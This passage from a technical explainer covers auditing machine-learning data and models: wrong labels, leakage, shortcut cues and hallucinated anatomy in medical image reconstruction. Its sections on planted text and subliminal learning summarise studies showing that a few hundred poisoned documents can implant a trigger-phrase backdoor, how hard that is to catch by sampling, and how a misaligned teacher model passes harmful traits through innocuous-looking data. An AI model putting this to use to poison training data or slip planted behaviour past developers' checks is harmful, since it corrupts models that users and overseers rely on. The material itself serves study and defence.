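Confident learning works better where mistakes are less systematic. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that the method estimated 22.9% of labels were wrong in data where 19.7% were, although about a quarter of the labels it flagged were right. On CIFAR-100N, which contains photographs labeled by crowd workers, it estimated 34.7% when the true figure was 41.3%. The comparison required four extra training runs, which is expensive for a large model.

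Testers can also check the items that every available model gets wrong. Haolin Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of ImageNet overall. Such a list is useful for finding errors but is a poor basis for a "hard" test. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that a model persistently failed on, includes many from ImageNet, and 32% of these have no correct label among the accepted answers. Having people check the selected images seems to help. In ImageNet-A, where annotators picked out clear pictures of single objects, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet. But like confident learning, a search for shared failures cannot find a wrong label that the models have learned to predict.

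To find those, people have to read a random sample from each class, using written criteria. This works well for estimating the error rate. An earlier sample of 1,000 training pages from each RVL-CDIP category suggested that 9.8% of the labels were faulty, while the full review of the training pages found 10.45%. The sample took about a twentieth of the reading. However, a sample can't locate every wrong label, and it may miss patterns that only appear across thousands of pages.

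Wrong labels can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that larger models reproduced systematic labeling errors more closely than smaller ones. Correcting the labels did not change the rankings on the existing test sets. On ImageNet, however, if originally mislabeled images became 6% more common, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 when scored on corrected labels.

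### Leaks between training and test data

Data leakage is information in the training data that reveals test answers and so inflates the test score. Suppose a hospital has ten scans from each of 100 patients, and all ten scans of a patient have the same diagnosis. A developer randomly picks 800 scans for training and uses the other 200 for testing. For each test scan, about seven other scans of the same patient are then in the training set, so the model is tested almost entirely on patients it was trained on.

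Imagine that the model diagnoses 70% of new patients correctly. It also recognises the patient in half the test scans, perhaps from an implant or the shape of a bone, and repeats the diagnosis it learned. Its test score is

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 85\%$$

If the developer puts 80 patients in the training set and the other 20 in the test set, the score falls to about 70%, which is what the hospital should expect with new patients. This test is fair but less precise, because 200 scans from 20 patients may carry little more information than 20 independent cases. The developer can make better use of the data by repeating the split with different patients held out.

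Splitting by scan is one of several such mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews of published research from 17 fields, which identified 329 papers with leakage. The 2023 version in the journal *Patterns* gives 294. One review of radiology research found problems in all 62 papers it covered, and one of software engineering research found them in 11 of 58. These numbers don't give the share of all papers with leakage, because reviewers are more likely to publish when they find a problem.

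Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four involve poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, using test data when preparing the inputs, using it when choosing the variables, and leaving copies of the same record in both sets. A fifth is an input that stands in for the answer, such as a blood-pressure drug in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The other three make the test differ from the model's intended use. A developer may train on data from after the test period, test on people who are also in the training set, or test on an unrepresentative selection.

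Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every such claim failed because of leakage, and the complex models did not perform substantially better once the errors were corrected. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone, so they propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" justifying why each type of leakage is absent. An outside tester should also ask for the code that splits the data, since a developer may be sincerely mistaken about what the software does.

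Duplicates are hard to find when they are not exact copies. The usual tool, perceptual hashing, gives nearly identical images the same short code. Larson and Leach explain that it misses a page scanned twice with different noise and two purchase orders filled in on the same form. They count the purchase orders as duplicates because the layout reveals the document type.

Their own search used a network to find the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the printed details and text of each pair. It found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set for 35.2% of test pages. The rate was 82% for specifications, which often share a template, but only 4% for handwritten pages. When they checked the search against pairs they had judged by hand, it made no false matches but missed about one true match in six, so the real overlap is probably higher. The separate validation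 set had almost the same overlap, so the duplicates run through the whole collection and a new random split would not solve the problem.

Correcting these faults can raise or lower the score. Larson and Leach removed duplicates, corrected labels and fixed the collection's other defects, and the 13 models they retrained became 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. Leakage raises a score and wrong labels usually lower it, so the overall score can look believable even when the data has both faults.

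Language models have their own form of leakage, when test questions turn up in the pretraining text.

### Planted text

Pretraining text has no labels to check, but it contains false statements. Some contradict other documents, and Alansari and Luqman list conflicting training data as one cause of contradictory answers. Others may come from data poisoning, in which someone inserts material into training data to make a model err or misbehave.

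Daniel Alber and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They trained language models with up to 4 billion weights on ordinary text after replacing a small share of it with false medical articles. Clinicians judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. In one experiment, replacing 0.001% of the training text with about 2,000 false articles about vaccines increased harmful content in the answers by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

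The team also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but judging by the reported scores, about a fifth of its alarms were false. The study did not show that anyone had poisoned a medical chatbot in use. The models were also small and lacked the post-training that commercial chatbots receive.

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker does not necessarily need more documents as training sets grow, although a percentage like 0.001% suggests otherwise. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish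 after a certain phrase. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable.

Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a convincing false belief. It also leaves open whether the pattern holds for much larger models and whether the effect would survive full post-training. In both studies the researchers put the documents straight into the training set, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

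Reading a random sample is unlikely to reveal planting on this scale. If the largest model's training documents averaged about 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them. A team that read 400,000 at random, as many pages as the volunteers inspected in two years, would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the 250 planted documents. Searches for odd or repeated text can do better, but the searcher has to guess what the planted text looks like. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the planted behaviour either, unless it includes the trigger phrase.

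### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Sometimes even reading every document would not reveal a problem. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that appears unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists to leave only numbers in the required format and trained a student on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

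The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made prone to harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers rarely did.

A short calculation shows how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change $\delta$ to those weights. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

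$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Like this calculation, their proof covers a single small step and doesn't show how strong the trait will become.

The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which fits the calculation. It also didn't appear when the researchers put the number lists in the student's prompt instead of training on them. Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts used to generate the data, usually suppressed it. Still, a developer who trains a new version of a model on text from an older version may well start from the same weights. A reviewer can't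 see the risk in the numbers, so the most useful thing to know is which model wrote them.

### Records, duplicates and tracing

A useful provenance record lists each dataset's source and date, who or what labeled it, which model wrote any generated text, and any later filtering. Keeping this record during collection takes modest but steady work, while reconstructing it later may be impossible. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often made errors in the licences they did list. Licences are among the easier details to record, so records of labeling and filtering are probably even less complete.

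Removing duplicates also helps prevent leakage and keep repeated text from having too much influence. Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found in 2021 that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models they trained on text without the duplicates reproduced memorised text about ten times less often. But comparing billions of passages takes a lot of computing, and a strict rule can remove useful material. Deleting every duplicated specification from RVL-CDIP's test set, for example, would leave less than a fifth of that category. Removing duplicates also doesn't help against planted documents that are all worded differently.

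After a model gives a wrong answer, a developer can try to trace it to the training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens within seconds for passages that match a model's output word for word. It works only if someone has kept and indexed the whole training set, which outsiders can rarely get for commercial models. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, and a false claim that the model paraphrased may have no match.

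Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how the loss on an output $q$ would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example $z$:

$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the direction in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and $H$ describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the weights change. A negative value means that the example made the output more likely. For a model with 52 billion weights, $H$ would have nearly $3 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximation to a model of that size in 2023, but they could search only part of its training text. The method scores examples one at a time, so it may also miss an error that hundreds of documents each made slightly more likely.

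## Testing whether a classifier has learned the wrong cue

A dataset can have correct labels, no duplicates and no planted text and still teach a classifier a shortcut, because training uses any cue that predicts the label.

In machine learning, relying on a shortcut is often called "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reacting to his questioners' slight facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

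### Why training favours the shortcut

Suppose half the chest images in a hospital's archive come from sick patients and half from healthy ones. One scanner prints a small mark in the corner, and staff use it mainly for people who are very ill. The mark therefore appears on 90% of the sick patients' images and 10% of the healthy patients'. A model that reads only the mark is right about 90% of each group, so it scores 90% on a held-out test. At a second hospital, the mark appears on the same share $m$ of both groups. The model is now right about a share $m$ of the sick and $1-m$ of the healthy, and its accuracy is

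$$\tfrac{1}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m) = 50\%$$

whatever $m$ is.

Training can give the mark more weight than a real sign of disease. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals, and is unrelated to the mark among the sick and among the healthy. In the archive, the mark multiplies the odds of sickness by nine (0.9/0.1) and the shadow multiplies them by four (0.8/0.2). A missing mark divides the odds by nine, and a missing shadow divides them by four.

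| What the image contains | Odds of sickness | Probability of sickness |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and shadow | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Mark only | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Shadow only | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Neither | 1 to 36 | 3% |

The most accurate model for this archive classifies a patient as sick exactly when the mark is present, and the shadow changes only its confidence. A model that used the shadow alone would score 80% at both hospitals, but a developer who compared the two models in-house would reject it. If the mark appears on half the images at the second hospital, the model the developer kept will give one patient in ten a wrong answer with 97% confidence.

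### The cases that made the fault known

In the best-known example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. The other was a deep network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet. They did almost equally well at recognizing horses, with average precision of 80.45 and 81.60 out of 100, respectively.

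Heat maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the output, showed that the older classifier relied mostly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in one picture after the researchers edited out the tag, and it called a sports car a horse when they added the tag to a picture of the car. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

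In medicine, the wrong cue can be the hospital an image came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A model trained on images from both had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

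Ranking the images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test, and a network could identify an image's hospital in more than 99.9% of cases. To test whether this mattered, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. Making pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other raised the in-house score but not the score in Indiana. Still, the pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained at a single hospital. Pooling may well have helped, though by much less than you would expect from the in-house score.

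This problem was more extreme in the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers in a hurry took images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their network performed well on held-out images but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Performance dropped by a similar amount when they trained on the Valencia images and tested on the first set, even though the Valencia positives and negatives came from the same region.

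*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a system that learned a misleading rule from accurate records. The system was trained in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it learned that asthma lowers the risk. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and fewer of them died because of that treatment. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could safely go home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer type of model that graphs each variable's effect, which allowed doctors to spot the rule and remove it.

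### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build a small classifier on top of a foundation model, a large network already trained on unlabeled data or on images with captions. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, preprint 2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) showed that the classifier can inherit a shortcut from that model.

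A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned to match medical images with their captions, was 88.6% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative images. It got every NIH image right, but it misclassified 40% of the uninfected patients from the other source as positive. That source supplied only 25 negative images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Heat maps of image pairs showed that PubMedCLIP treated two COVID-19 images as similar because both had writing on them. Writing helps match images to captions, which probably explains why the model gives it so much weight.

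The team found the same flaw in CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives. When they put a logo on every picture in a test of truck types, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the internal features that responded most strongly to text, its accuracy on the pictures with logos was 85.0%. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not rely on the logo, but they relied more on the people holding fish than on the fish. The 4.5-point drop is much smaller than the one in Valencia. But a fault in a foundation model can reach every product built on it, and each developer would have to discover it separately.

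Newer network designs also have this problem. Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found and reduced false cues in four medical datasets. Some of the cues were planted for the experiment and others were already there. The affected models included vision transformers, which are newer than the networks in the early cases. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that collecting more images doesn't reliably fix the problem, since a larger collection can have the same bias. The software it describes checks large X-ray collections before training and suggests which images a person should review.

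### Equal scores, different cues

The data in the archive with the scanner mark favour the shortcut, but sometimes data favour neither cue. In a hypothetical third archive, every sick patient's image has both the mark and the shadow, and no healthy patient's image has either. A model that uses the mark and a model that uses the shadow would both score 100% on this archive, but on images from elsewhere, one may fail while the other keeps working.

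D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. If $R(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ on data like the training data, and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter, these models form the set

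$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \;:\; R(f) \le \min_g R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

An ordinary test cannot distinguish the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. Which one the developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary training choices. They then ran stress tests, which check performance on particular groups, altered conditions or edited inputs. In every field, models that scored nearly the same on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests. Developers can guard against this by training several copies, stress testing each, and releasing only a copy that passes. One copy passing is little evidence that the next will, even if the developer retrains it on the same data with the same code.

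Retraining won't reveal a shortcut that all the copies share. Every copy trained on the 90% archive will probably follow the mark, so the copies will tend to be right or wrong on the same cases, and their agreement could look like reliability. D'Amour and colleagues cite a real skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate model on those data had to use the ink.

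### Tests for a suspected shortcut

The most direct test is to measure the model's performance at a site that supplied no training data. In the scanner example, accuracy drops obviously, from 90% to 50%, but real results are often less clear. Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around the score of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A drop can also have a cause other than a wrong cue, such as a different definition of the disease. To check for this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained.

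An outside test misses any shortcut that also works at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back, at hospitals outside their training data. If men are more likely to test positive at both the original and new sites, a model can score better at both by recognising men. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, and for only some of the performance that remained in Valencia. The asthma rule would probably pass an outside test too, because other hospitals also give these patients extra care.

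Testing by subgroup requires a record of where each image came from and what it contains, but it doesn't require a second site. The network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on the two together, but 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai. Much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. In the scanner example, the groups that expose the problem are sick patients without the mark and healthy patients with it. The model that relies on the mark gets all of them wrong, but they make up only a tenth of the archive, or 20 images in a test of 200. The first COVID-19 dataset had no such groups because each source supplied only one label. Testers also can't group images by a cue they haven't thought to record.

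The strongest evidence that a classifier relies on a suspected cue comes from changing only that cue. DeGrave and colleagues did this with laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that indicate the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker did, but, judging by the reported significance level, four raised the odds for the negative image more than the marker did. Without this comparison, a tester could easily mistake a network that reacts to any change in the image for one that relies on markers.

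Some cues are hard to edit because they are spread over the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to look for such cues in the data before anyone trains the diagnostic model. The method is to train networks to respond to a single property, such as sharpness, and check whether that property alone separates positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Finding no cue rules out only the properties for which someone has built a detector. Finding a cue in the data also doesn't prove that a given model uses it, so the tester still has to alter the sharpness and see whether the output changes.

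### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

The tests above take place before release. Once a system is in use, a filter can compare each new input with the training data and send unfamiliar ones to a person. Softmax confidence makes a poor filter, so developers often measure distance instead. A simple version is the detector that Kauffmann and colleagues call D2Neighbors. It gives an input $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \, \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2$$

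where $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the training images and softmin is a smoothed version of the minimum. An image close to at least one training image gets a low score, and the software flags anything above a chosen cut-off.

Such a filter can catch a scan from a new type of machine, or a photograph of a foot sent to a chest X-ray reader. It won't catch a healthy patient's X-ray with the scanner mark on it, because one training image in twenty is just like it.

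The filter can also rely on a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues gave the detector D2Neighbors only flawless examples of manufactured goods, such as bottles and pills, then used it to find defects in photographs. It missed 4% of the defects at first, but 26% after the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away fine pixel noise. The detector had been relying partly on that noise. A more sophisticated detector, PatchCore, also lost accuracy. Blurring the images first restored most of the performance of both. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector it studied used wrong cues in at least some cases, each in its own way, and that combining several detectors reduced the problem. A team that relies on such a filter should test it for shortcuts as well, starting with how it responds to harmless changes such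 as a software update.

### What heat maps can contribute

All of these tests work better if the tester has some idea of what the wrong cue might be, and heat maps are the usual way to get one. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. When it reaches the image, every pixel $p$ has a relevance $R_p$, and together these add up to the original score:

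$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The method has often found shortcuts that people had missed, including the horse tag and the writing on the COVID-19 images. But looking at maps one at a time is slow and people overlook things, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used software to group similar maps. For horses, it found four strategies in the older classifier: one relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. It also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The developers had made pictures square by repeating the border pixels to fill in the edges, and the network had learned to associate plain blue filling with aeroplanes. The team had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

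Some heat maps may not reflect what the network computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that explains the network should change completely. Some did, but those from a method called guided backpropagation barely changed, which suggests that they mostly trace the edges in the picture. Nishanth Arun and colleagues (2021) applied this test and others to eight methods on chest X-rays, and each method failed at least one.

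Alexander Binder and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop relevance propagation, replied in 2023 that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. Maps of meaningless noise can score well on it because they change so much. When only the upper layers are random, strong signals from the layers below still tend to dominate the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. These are good reasons not to choose a method by this test alone, but they don't justify trusting a map that stays the same when the whole network is random.

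In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanation methods would reveal those cues to a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods did badly, especially when the cue had no obvious location, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to a planted cue that the network did not use. Even an accurate map shows only where the network found its evidence, so a bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network was responding to signs of pneumonia or to the sharpness of the image.

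DeGrave and colleagues dealt with this by using their maps to identify possible cues, which they then tested. The maps highlighted the markers and the patients' shoulders, so the team edited both to see whether the output changed. When they moved the shoulders in one negative image to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive images, the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold.

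## Checking scans and transcripts for invented content

The tests for shortcuts don't check whether the image itself is accurate. In MRI and CT, software computes the image from raw measurements before a classifier or radiologist sees it, and a neural network that does this can add or remove anatomy. Similarly, a speech recognition network can write sentences that nobody spoke.

### Why the measurements don't settle the image

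An MRI machine records spatial frequencies, which describe how much coarse and fine pattern the image contains. A CT machine records X-ray projections from many angles. Hospitals want to take fewer of these readings because that shortens an MRI scan and lowers the radiation dose of a CT scan. The software that builds the image must then make up for the missing readings with assumptions about what bodies look like, which a neural network learns from its training images.

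Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The images (5, 5) and (9, 1) fit the measurement equally well. A network trained mostly on even tissue will produce (5, 5), while one trained on tissue with a bright spot on the left will produce (9, 1). If half the training images were (9, 1) and half (1, 9), a network trained to minimise the average squared error would produce (5, 5), which matches none of the training images.

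In general, the readings are

$$y = Ax + e$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values, the matrix $A$ describes how the scanner turns an image into readings, and $e$ is noise. If there are fewer readings than pixels, some patterns $n$ have no effect on the readings at all, so $An = 0$. These patterns form the null space of $A$. In the example, (4, −4) is one of them, because it adds up to zero. Adding such a pattern to an image gives

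$$A(x + n) = Ax + An = Ax$$

A tester who compares the network's image with the readings will therefore find perfect agreement whether or not the network has invented the spot.

In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, a review by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) stress that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail the device did not measure. Some software keeps the measured part of the image fixed and lets the network fill in only the rest. That would rule out (6, 5), which has the wrong sum, but not (9, 1).

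The review defines a hallucination in a medical device as a plausible error, which may be harmful or harmless for the task. Errors from older reconstruction methods tend to be streaks or blurring that a radiologist recognises and can sometimes switch off. Granstedt and colleagues point out that a network could make fewer serious errors than an older method and still leave patients worse off, because its errors are harder to notice.

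### Added and removed anatomy

If the true image is (5, 5) and the network produces (9, 1), it has added a structure, and if it makes the reverse error, it has removed one. Both errors happen in practice. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces a published example of each from 2020. A reconstructed brain has an extra sulcus, a groove between the folds of its surface, and a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, looks intact. A missing structure is probably harder to catch, because the radiologist sees nothing in the picture that would prompt a second look.

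Such errors also occur outside research competitions. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) cites a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial package for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and the evaluators ruled out lesions by checking other images from the same examination. The 84.8% includes artefacts of every kind, so the share of sequences with convincing false anatomy is probably lower.

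### Comparing the image with the truth

If a tester has a fully sampled scan of the same patient, the obvious check is to subtract one image from the other. The resulting error map mixes several faults, including noise and an inaccurate model of the scanner. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, separate out the errors that come from the network's assumptions. They split any image into a part that the readings determine and a part that they don't:

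$$x = A^{+}A\,x + (I - A^{+}A)\,x$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $A^{+}$, the pseudoinverse, gives the smallest image that fits a set of readings. The image (9, 1) splits into a first part, (5, 5), and a second part, (4, −4). A null-space hallucination map shows how the second part of the network's image differs from that of the true image. In practice, Bhadra and colleagues also assign to the second part any pattern that the scanner registers so weakly that noise would hide it. In their simulations, ordinary error maps were sometimes not enough to identify particular hallucinations.

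The method needs the true image and the matrix $A$, which an outside tester often can't get from the manufacturer. For a full-size scanner, the calculation can also need more memory than a computer has. Someone also has to decide how large a difference counts, and there is no general rule for this.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developed a check that does without the matrix. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation, and it works as follows:

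1. Cut a small patch from the network's image and the matching patch from a reference image made from complete data. For CT, the team used patches of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Divide each patch into bands of spatial frequency, from coarse to fine, and measure how well the two patches agree in each band.
3. Find the frequency at which the agreement falls below a set level, such as 0.5.
4. Flag the patch if that frequency is below a cut-off, which the tester chooses in advance from patches already known to contain hallucinations.

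The agreement in band $q$ is

$$\mathrm{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum_{k \in q} \hat f_1(k)\,\hat f_2^{*}(k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in q} |\hat f_1(k)|^2 \; \sum_{k \in q} |\hat f_2(k)|^2}}$$

where $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the frequency components of the two patches and the star marks the complex conjugate. The finest bands are mostly noise and disagree even between two good scans, while the coarsest usually agree. Hallucinations tend to show up in between.

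The team trained a network to increase the resolution of coarse CT images fourfold, using smooth-looking scans of six patients, and tested it on 188 images of a seventh. sFRC flagged 3.7% of the patches when the seventh patient's images had the same smooth processing, and 6.5% when they had sharper processing. The network had added plaque-like structures and, in one place, turned fat into air. Radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, so that error could change a diagnosis.

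These percentages include flaws other than invented anatomy. When the team enlarged the sharper images by simple interpolation, which blurs images but doesn't use training data to invent detail, sFRC flagged 39% of the patches. The team also tuned sFRC on five images of the test patient, so it is unclear how well the settings would work for other people. sFRC missed some hallucinated patches, although it often caught the same fault in a neighbouring slice.

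Kc and colleagues also compared sFRC with hallucination maps on four brain scans of children, reconstructed by a network trained on scans of adults. The two methods mostly marked the same places. Both missed a region where the network had thickened the grey matter, and the maps also missed a groove that the network had partly erased. An image that passes either check may therefore still be inaccurate.

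### Conformal prediction and CHEM

Another way to find suspicious details is to check whether an error is too large to be one of the network's ordinary errors. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calculate a margin guaranteed to contain a set proportion of new ones.

A tester can record how far off a network is on some quantity in 99 images for which the true value is known, then add a new image from the same source. If the 100 images are interchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 by size. There is then a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. If the 90th smallest error is 3 units, the range from 3 below the network's output to 3 above it will contain the true value for 90% of new images. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the errors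 are distributed, but it is an average over many images and can fail for images from a different scanner.

CHEM first breaks each image into wavelets, which are small ripples of different sizes at different places. An invented edge or texture then shows up as a few large numbers instead of a slight change in many pixels. For each wavelet $j$, the method calculates a margin $R_j$ meant to contain the true value 99% of the time. The score is the amount by which the truth falls outside it:

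$$h_j = \max\bigl(|\hat x_j - x_j| - R_j,\; 0\bigr)$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the network's value and $x_j$ the true one. The method caps each score and averages the scores over all wavelets and test images.

The team used CHEM on networks that sharpen telescope pictures of galaxies, testing them on 2,232 pictures. One common design, the U-Net, invented visible texture when trained on squared error. After a certain point in training, its error on the training pictures kept falling while its hallucination score rose, so a developer who watched only the error would have trained it for too long. On everyday photographs, a model called DPS had a good average squared error but some very poor CHEM scores, while another, RAM, had a worse squared error but was among the best on CHEM.

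A good CHEM score can be misleading because the margin comes from the network's own past errors. A network that was always off by exactly 5 units would get a margin of 5 and a perfect score. Testers should read the score alongside an ordinary measure of error. The method also needs the true image, and the team has not yet tried it on medical scans.

CHEM and hallucination maps agreed on few pixels in one galaxy picture. The team compared the 1% of pixels that each method marked most strongly. Depending on the type of wavelet, the pixels marked by both made up 3% to 5% of those marked by either. Chance alone would give about 0.5%, so the methods have something in common, but each leaves out most of what the other marks. Nobody has a definitive list of the hallucinations in a picture to show which method is right.

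### Provoking the error

The checks described so far need a true image of the same subject. A tester can instead look for instability, meaning that a tiny change in the readings causes a large change in the image.

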